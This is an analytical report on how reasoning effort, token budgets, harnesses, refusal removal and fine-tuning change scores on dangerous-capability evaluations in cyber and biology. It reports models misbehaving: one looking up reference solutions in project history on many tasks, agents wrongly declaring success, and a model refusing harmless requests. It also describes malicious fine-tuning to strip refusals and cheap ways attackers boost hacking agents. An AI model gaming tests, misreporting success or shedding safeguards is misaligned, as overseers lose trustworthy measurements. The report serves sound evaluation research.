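A model succeeds on this measure if any attempt is right. A reasoning mode that runs parallel chains has to return one answer, so it gets the full benefit only if it can pick out a correct chain. If it picks at random, its success rate stays at *p* no matter how many chains it runs.

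Choosing the best of several attempts is easy when the task is to make a program run faster, or in a hacking challenge, where the model either finds the hidden flag or doesn't. Checking a biological protocol requires a laboratory trial, so a novice with five protocols may have no idea which one is correct.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how far real selection falls short of pass@k. OpenAI's o1, at low effort, fixed 21.0% of a set of real software bugs. If it had a 21% chance on every bug, at least one of two runs would succeed 38% of the time. The researchers ran it twice, kept the run that another model rated as relying less on internal reasoning, and got 27.3%. The shortfall comes partly from imperfect selection and partly from differences between the bugs, since two runs tend to fail on the same hard ones.

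The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has directly compared long runs with parallel ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models a fixed number of tokens per task and calculated how often the models would succeed if they spent all the tokens on one run or split them equally between ten. They also measured how much the models improved when the budget for a single run rose above the level that testers normally use.

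| Benchmark | Kind of task | Gain from a larger budget (points) | One long run | Ten short runs, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics with code | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

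Splitting the token budget across several runs helped most on questions that a model answers without tools. When the model has to work in a loop with tools, a tenth of the budget is often too little to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs began to outperform a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on TerminalBench this took between five and ten million. Larger budgets brought only small gains on the two software benchmarks, partly because the usual budgets are already large.

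The figures for ten runs count a task as solved if any run solved it, so they show what parallel chains could achieve if a correct answer were always selected. That is a serious limitation for the question-answering benchmarks, which have the largest gains and no automatic check. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer within a run, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

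### Which tests should gain most

Exploit development should be among the tasks that gain most from extra reasoning, because it has many steps, an early mistake can ruin the rest, and the model can run its code to see whether it works. Research engineering should benefit for similar reasons, at least when the model can measure its progress, as in speeding up a training script. AISI's *More compute, more capability* supports this view. It reports that gains appear strongest in code, cyber and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

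The AISI experiments, however, lengthened the whole run. McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning setting high throughout their main experiment and capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call, so a larger budget allowed more steps but not more reasoning before each step. On hacking tasks, the success rates of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million tokens per run. This is good evidence that more steps help in cyber tasks, but a mode like Deep Think uses more tokens per step, which leaves fewer steps under a fixed budget.

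Extra reasoning should also help with troubleshooting laboratory work, which involves considering several possible causes and ruling them out. A common test of this skill is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about problems with complex virology protocols. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini did particularly well on virology benchmarks. But these models differ from older ones in their training as well as in how long they reason, and Google's biology results for 2.5 Deep Think have the same problem. A large gain in biology from extra reasoning is therefore more a reasonable expectation than a measured result.

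Tests of recall should gain least from extra reasoning. A longer chain of thought can help a model rule out wrong options, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. This may be why HealthBench scores barely moved with larger budgets, though McFadyen and colleagues suspected that the automatic grader and their own scaffold also contributed.

Extra reasoning also does little for a model that lacks the right tools. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), an agent did poorly on challenges that rely on programs its environment did not support, such as Burp Suite, a tool for testing web applications. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that four agent set-ups in one competition solved every cryptography challenge, but agents as a group trailed human teams by about ten percentage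 points on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Reverse engineering often needs complicated sequences of tools as well as multi-step reasoning, so a reasoning mode would address only part of the difficulty.

### Most of the gain comes early

More reasoning can clearly help Gemini 3.1 Pro when it works in a loop with tools. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, the model completed 55% of its five-task episodes at low reasoning effort and all of them at high effort. In a harder version of the test, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, but the difference in the harder version is too large to put down to chance. The ordinary version of the model is already a reasoning model, so Google's test with and without Deep Think compared a lot of reasoning with even more.

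Raising effort seems to help much less at the top of the range. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the analysis of particle-physics data, which is close to research engineering. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 never scored above 11% of an expert's reference analysis. Its average scores at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, and a session at maximum effort cost about twice as much as one at the default. The upper three levels can't be ranked, because each had only three sessions and scores at the default ranged from 8% to 89%. The gap between low effort and the rest is much clearer. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), model-building agents clearly used more tokens at higher effort, but their performance appeared to improve only on some measures.

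The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has found a similar pattern across several generations of models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns, with performance levelling off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied. It also estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute, which makes heavy reasoning an expensive way to match a stronger model.

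Some of the gains from extra reasoning may not reflect ability. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the reference solution in the project's history on 15.9% of software tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

### How a reasoning mode can lower a score

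Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean a model's tendency to rely on its own predictions when it should act and check the results. They analysed 4,018 runs on software tasks. Some models kept planning and hardly acted. Others sent several commands at once, each depending on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first had worked. A third group gave up or declared the task finished because of what they expected to happen.

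Runs with more overthinking tended to fail more often, but a hard task could cause both the overthinking and the failure. And o1 still fixed more bugs at high effort (29.1%) than at low effort (21.0%). Overthinking probably reduced o1's benefit from extra reasoning without eliminating it.

Agents also often stop too early in cyber tests. In *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities, they gave up or wrongly declared success in roughly 30% of cases. This figure shows how much a change in stopping behaviour could move a cyber score, although it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort.

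In broader comparisons, more reasoning effort often did not help agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement in accuracy from higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. The benchmarks covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but not hacking, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Sun and colleagues saw reversals in newer models too. On a later version of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved. They ran each agentic task only once per effort level, and in a follow-up with four runs, such losses occurred about as often as chance would produce. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that high effort damages a model's ability, though they do show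 that the highest setting doesn't always produce the best score.

Extra reasoning most clearly lowers accuracy on tasks that researchers designed to have that effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant numbers or code to the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models repeatedly returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them.

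The researchers call this inverse scaling, and they did not find it on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Hacking challenges often contain long logs and files irrelevant to the solution, so a similar effect could occur there, but the researchers didn't test this. When predicting students' grades, several models relied on the wrong factors after longer reasoning, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. A lower score in a reasoning mode can therefore be a sign that the testers need a better prompt.

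Reasoning can also change a model's strategy. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a game in which an imposter has to eliminate the other players without being found out. GPT-5-mini won 58% of its games as the imposter at the original effort setting but only 5 of 24 at high effort. Its plans show that it kept waiting for a moment without witnesses while the other players completed their missions. This result is exploratory and covers only one model, but Google's stealth challenges involve a similar choice between caution and progress, so a model could fail one by being too careful.

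Time and token limits affect a reasoning mode more than an ordinary one. In a hypothetical test with a budget of one million tokens, a model that uses 5,000 per step can take 200 steps, while one that uses 25,000 can take only 40. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) suggests that a 15-minute limit may have stopped agents from finishing multi-stage attacks, though it did not compare reasoning settings. Google DeepMind lists occasional slowness and timeouts among the known limitations of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

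In a task that runs in real time, extra reasoning can lower a model's score even without a formal limit. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents on 36 tasks in the video game *League of Legends*. No model completed more tasks at high effort than at low effort. GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort, and its success rate fell by a third. Delay is an obvious possible cause, but GPT-5.6 Sol's response times did not rise steadily with effort, so the experiment can't separate the effect of slow responses from that of poor decisions.

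Refusals can also lower a score, because a model that declines to attempt a hacking challenge fails it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9% lower than 2.5 Pro on following instructions safely. The company gave no refusal rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber tests, so refusals could account for some of the difference between the two settings.

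The scaffold can also be a poor fit. One that handles a single command at a time will produce errors when a model sends five. A simple scaffold may run the reasoning mode at every step, even trivial ones such as listing the files in a folder. Sun and colleagues found that on easy tasks that a model could solve at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. A better scaffold would save the reasoning mode for difficult steps, and a test without such a scaffold may underestimate what the mode could do.

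### When a better attempt loses at equal cost

Suppose an ordinary attempt at a task succeeds 2% of the time and costs one unit, while an attempt in a reasoning mode succeeds 10% of the time and costs ten. A budget of 100 pays for 100 ordinary attempts or ten with the mode. The chances of at least one success are

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - 0.90^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

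A reasoning attempt is five times as likely to succeed as an ordinary one, but it uses ten times as much of the budget, so reasoning mode is still less likely to produce a success on the same budget. To break even, a reasoning attempt would have to succeed about 18% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of ten ordinary attempts succeeds. More generally, if a reasoning attempt uses *c* times as much of the budget as an ordinary attempt with success rate *p*, it needs a success rate of at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*c* to break even, whatever the size of the budget.

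If the ordinary model never solves a task and the reasoning mode solves it 5% of the time, the same budget of ten attempts gives the reasoning mode a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of solving it at least once. The ordinary model's chance stays at 0% no matter how many attempts it gets.

A total score can hide the reasoning mode's advantage on the second kind of task. In a test with eight tasks of the first kind and two of the second, the ordinary model would solve 6.9 on average and the reasoning mode 6.0. The ordinary model would score higher even though only the reasoning mode can solve the two tasks of the second kind, which could be the most important ones for a threshold decision.

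Testers also need to apply the pass@k formula to each task separately, because using an average success rate can overstate the result. If a model succeeds 4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average is 2%. With that average, the formula gives 87% of tasks solved within 100 attempts, but the model would actually solve about 49%.

An attacker can also combine settings. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if an outside check showed a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with the highest effort alone to 88.6%, and cost 17.4% less. Some of the gain comes from having a second attempt. But if the best configuration combines an ordinary mode with a reasoning mode, testing each separately will miss it.

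### What Google's cyber comparison can show

In Google DeepMind's cyber tests, Deep Think performed worse at equal cost and no better at high levels of inference.

Counting cost makes sense if the question is what an attacker with a limited budget could do. Google's cyber CCL no longer requires a large cut in the cost of attacks, but cost still affects how many people can afford an attack and how often they can try. Pass@k also suits hacking, because an attacker can often practise on a copy of the target software and will know when an exploit works.

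Comparing modes at equal cost is less useful for judging a well-funded group. McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both small and large budgets, because together they show what poorly resourced and well-resourced attackers could do. AISI notes that as the cost per token falls, capabilities that were once too expensive can become affordable. A mode that scores lower at equal cost today can therefore still matter for a threshold meant to give early warning.

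Failed attempts may also hurt an attacker much more than the computing bill does. A hundred tries against a defended company network could alert its security staff, a risk that a practice system doesn't pose. An attacker who gets only one attempt is better off with a 10% chance of success than a 2% chance, even at ten times the price. The case against comparing scores at equal cost is even stronger in biology, where nobody can cheaply check a hundred answers to find the right one. Google's cyber result is therefore not a reason to leave Deep Think out of CBRN tests.

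Google didn't say whether "cost" meant tokens, computing time, its own expenses or the price to a customer. The choice can change a comparison considerably. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues' method of starting at low effort and retrying failures was 4.8% cheaper than always using extra-high effort when they counted only the provider's bill, and 19.5% cheaper when they added the value of the user's waiting time. Waiting time might not matter to someone running an automated attack overnight.

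Google's statement about high levels of inference addresses the biggest weakness of an equal-cost comparison. With a budget of 1,000, both settings in the first example would solve the task almost every time, so the ordinary model's advantage would disappear. In the second example, the ordinary model would still be at 0%, while the mode would reach 99%. A large budget therefore distinguishes an inefficient mode from one that can do something new. Google's results look like the first example, with Deep Think behind at equal cost and no better at a high level of inference. However, overthinking, refusals or an unsuitable scaffold could also produce these results, and an attacker might be able to fix those faults in the set-up.

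The strength of this evidence depends on which challenges Google used, which it didn't specify. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved nearly all the hard key skills challenges, so a reasoning mode had almost no room to do better. It had completed none of the simulated attacks, so a result on those depends on whether Deep Think had enough attempts to show a small chance of success. A mode that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, but only a 2% chance of failing 75 times in a row. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts per challenge. Google didn't publish the number for Deep Think in February, when each attempt presumably cost much more to run.

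## What more elicitation effort adds to a score

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored from 17.5% to 99.9% on one benchmark, depending on how much it reasoned and which software it ran in. A score can also change with the token budget, the number of attempts, extra training and who is using the model. How much each of these adds depends mostly on what was limiting the model. For example, a bigger token budget helps a model that ran out of tokens but not one that refuses the task.

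### Token budgets and attempts

AISI has measured how the token budget affects results on hacking tasks over an unusually wide range of budgets. On its suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached ten million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. The tasks that models solve only late in a long run include some of the harder ones, which matter most for a threshold.

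All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on these tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the test was lenient. They compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at half the budget, converted the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and called growth weak only if it was below one point. A model could pass by gaining two points for ten times the tokens, so the result does not show how much a larger budget would add.

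AISI has also tested models on a much longer task, a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

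McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on this range, including the newer Mythos Preview. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Mythos Preview had levelled off near the maximum score. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the model has reached its limit or that it has few steps left to complete. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one range and five runs per model.

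The budget also affects comparisons between models. On The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, while the newest models improved steeply beyond one million tokens. A test that stopped at one million would have missed much of the difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. To rule out luck, they counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. On hacking challenges, newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. They still gained more from a large budget, because the extra tokens let them solve harder tasks.

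A budget that was generous for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's. Longer tasks also need more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a power-law relationship between the time a human expert takes on a task and the tokens an agent uses, based on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks from AISI.

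Another simple change is to let the model submit more than one answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and ended a run when the answers began to repeat. From the first submission to the best result, scores rose by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. HealthBench scores had barely moved with a larger token budget, so anyone who had tested only the budget would have concluded that the models could not score higher on it.

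On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, but only 9.3 points without that feedback. Some of the larger gain presumably comes from working through a list of plausible answers until one is correct, which helps an attacker only when answers are easy to check.

### Tools and scaffolds

The Astra scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan moves. People can solve all the games. The benchmark does not measure dangerous capabilities, but ARC Prize, which runs it, tested the same model at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. Few published results from dangerous-capability tests include a comparison this complete.

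In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to replace older parts of long histories with a condensed version.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
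| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both harnesses. This is probably because in the Standard harness it had to work out again what it had already worked out a few moves earlier, unless it had put it in its notes. The adapter removed this handicap, which came from the test, without giving Astra any information about the games.

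More reasoning mostly went with lower cost here, presumably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves. Google found the opposite in its cyber tests, where Deep Think did worse than ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal cost. One possible explanation is that the scaffold discarded reasoning between steps, so Deep Think had to generate the same long chain of thought repeatedly, which raised its cost. Testers could check this at little expense.

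OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem two months before ARC Prize published Astra's scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and turning on compaction had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels in OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the claim more believable because they show a large gain from the same two changes.

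Comparing scores from different harnesses also makes it easy to exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so about 55 of the 92 points between the two published figures come from the difference between the models and 37 come from the change of harness. Comparing the models with the adapter could give a different split, because Sol would also have scored higher with it.

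ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third set-up, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board, searched for good moves and checked its predictions against what happened. In a maze game, it began with a program for finding routes and added others for combat and moving guards. A model that can program may therefore need fewer ready-made tools from testers, provided they give it somewhere to run its code.

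Google's own Project Zero security team presented Naptime, a scaffold for hacking tasks, in 2024, well before this. It gave language models tools that human researchers use to find software vulnerabilities, such as a debugger.

It is hard to know how far the Astra result applies to cyber tests. Attacking a network and playing the ARC-AGI-3 games both require an agent to explore, remember what it found and plan over many steps. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The safest conclusion is that memory between steps can matter more than reasoning effort, so testers should check whether it does in their own tests.

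### Removing refusals and training on the task

Safety training can hide a model's capabilities. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

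The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still answered general science questions about as well as before. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, giving it web browsing for both and a command line for hacking. The model ran at its highest reasoning effort throughout.

Biology scores rose substantially. The largest change was on a set of long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The original zero didn't measure the model's ability, so the increase doesn't show that the training taught it most of what it needed to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing.

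Extra training did less for practical troubleshooting. The researchers had found that the model lagged furthest behind experts at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, so they created training data for this skill, but the model still fell short of the experts. They also had it answer each multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer, which did not help.

In cybersecurity, the same team's efforts barely raised the model's scores. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on held-out professional-level ones. The score rose slightly, within the margin of error. In the simulated networks, the model completed none of the attacks without hints from the researchers. Supervised training on successful runs and having the model choose among several possible next steps each added at most four percentage points.

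The difference between the two domains has a plausible explanation. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either, because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Its most common failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and a little more training on hacking did not fix these problems.

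More attempts would have raised the cyber score, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching publicly available code for weaknesses, but making them against a live system would be much riskier.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model would have been, but it still isn't a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that further training on biological texts might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could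 not.

A group led by researchers at Princeton University got a large improvement in hacking for very little money. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took an open-weight coding model from the Qwen family and looked for ways in which an attacker could improve it without outside help. They tried five:

- making repeated attempts
- allowing more steps per attempt
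- having the model revise its instructions after each failure
- training it on its own successful runs
- having it redesign the workflow of its scaffold

Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40%, from 0.58 to about 0.81 or higher. The model did best when it revised its instructions, which worked better than simply retrying because the model could learn from each failure before the next attempt.

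The contrast with OpenAI's result is smaller than it looks. The Princeton group's main test consisted of 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students, while OpenAI measured its gains on professional challenges. The starting value of 0.58 is also the success rate for a single attempt, but the best improved figures allow several, so part of the 40% comes from counting more attempts.

The gains that need the least computation depend on repeated attempts, so they mostly help attackers who can practise on a copy of the target. An attacker who gets only one try has to improve the model in advance, by training it or redesigning its workflow, and Wei and colleagues found that these methods tended to need more computation.

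The training worked with only 33 successful runs as data. After five passes through these runs, the model did better on new tasks from the same competition, no matter how many attempts it was allowed. After ten passes, it did even better on the practice tasks when given one attempt, but its attempts had become more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

### The skill of the person using the model

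In all of these experiments, specialists set up the model and a program or a grader judged the output. Google's CBRN level concerns people with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask or how to use the answer. A model that does well when specialists set it up could be much less useful to these people.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on a virology workflow. They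 received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The result is therefore compatible with a considerable benefit as well as with harm.

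Other measures favoured the group with language models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the procedures, and for 21 of them, more of the group with models reached the stage. An analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that access to the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

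The participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for cell culture. They had more trouble with molecular cloning, because the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

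This suggests that weak models and inexperienced users both limited the benefit. The trial can't properly separate these two causes because it had no group of experts using the same models. In the cell culture task, the benefit did not clearly depend on participants' earlier experience with biology or language models, and heavier users were not clearly more successful. These comparisons are too imprecise to show that skill doesn't matter.

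It is unclear whether this is the trial that Google cited in November 2025, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The set-ups are similar, but Google said Panoplia Laboratories ran its trial, while Hong and most of the other researchers on this one are at the company Active Site. If it is the same trial, Google's reassuring CBRN verdict drew on a study whose main result was inconclusive.

The trial shows that a test can understate or overstate the risk from a model. When skilled testers put in more effort, they measure a higher capability, which is appropriate if the threshold concerns skilled attackers. But a high score on a biology benchmark may overstate how much the model would help novices. The participants used models from mid-2025, though, and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes would require less skill from its user.

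### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether ten points on a hacking test is a bigger improvement than ten points on a biology test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with some enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need *C*′ to reach it, then

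$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on that benchmark as much as training with five times the computation would. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Cost of each answer |
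|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on failures | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
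| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the study had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Adding them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The unit matters in safety work mainly because it shows that people who could never afford to train a frontier model can still improve one considerably. A safety buffer therefore has to cover more than the next generation of models, because the model a company has just tested may become more capable after release as people find better ways to use it.

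The numbers themselves need caution. For the agent in the table, called LATS, Davidson and colleagues also tried to estimate the gain on a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompting, and they assumed that its training had used about ten times as much computation. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent. If every tenfold increase in computation is worth 15 points, the gain is

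$$10^{39/15} \approx 400.$$

The assumed 15 points per tenfold increase is based on only two models, so the researchers called the estimate very uncertain. On one mathematics benchmark, the same kind of calculation gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of extra training and majority voting, which is mostly a sign that the method failed there.

The unit fails whenever additional training would barely raise the score, because even a modest improvement from elicitation then looks equivalent to an enormous amount of training. Refusals are an extreme case. A larger model with the same safety training would refuse the same questions and also score zero, so no amount of computation would match the effect of removing the refusals. A similar problem arises with tools, because a model that can't run code will never complete a task that requires it, however much training the model gets.

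The gain can also change with model size. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, tends to help large models more than small ones, so a figure from one scale may not apply at another. Some of the paper's comparisons use inefficiently trained models, which makes the enhancement look better than it is. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. Several of these enhancements have since become standard, and a model that already reasons step by step before it answers will gain little from a prompt to do so.

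### Which gains add up

If two enhancements were independent, their compute-equivalent gains would multiply, so gains of 5 and 10 would combine to 50. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower when both enhancements serve the same task, but they found too few studies to measure this. In one study, adding majority voting to extra training raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on simple mathematics problems and from 67 to 2,400 on university-level ones. The estimate of 2,400 is probably inflated, but the benefit of voting clearly varied with the benchmark.

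AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, shows how unevenly enhancements can contribute to a score. Its developers added six, one after another, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six slightly lowered the score, and two of the others account for nearly all the improvement. Each might have contributed a different amount if added in another order.

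Some forms of effort are worth little until another is in place. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks and solves a share *q* of those it attempts. Its score is

$$(1 - r)\,q.$$

If the model refuses 90% of the tasks, doubling *q* from 30% to 60% raises the score only from 3% to 6%. Once testers have removed the refusals, the same improvement adds 30 points. A team that tries better tools on a model that still refuses could easily conclude that tools don't help. The results on Humanity's Last Exam show that feedback and resubmission also reinforce each other.

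Using one form of elicitation effort can also reduce the gain from another. The Princeton group's model gained less from repeated attempts after heavy training on its own successes, because its attempts had become too similar. A long run and many short ones are also partly interchangeable. At the same total budget, several of the newest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested solved fewer FrontierMath problems in ten short runs than in a single long one. That comparison involves only twelve problems, but the advantage of splitting the budget was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks.

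Going from no reasoning effort to maximum effort added 27.5 points to Astra's score in the Standard harness and 1.9 points with the adapter. Astra had little room to improve with the adapter because it already scored 96.7% without any reasoning effort, so the smaller gain is only weak evidence that reasoning effort and a better harness provide the same benefit. Maximum effort cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 42% in the Standard harness and by 58% with the adapter, though the second figure may be partly chance because the adapter scores are so close together. The gains from reasoning effort and a better harness might well add up on harder tests, such as dangerous-capability tests that models mostly fail, where scores have plenty of room to rise.

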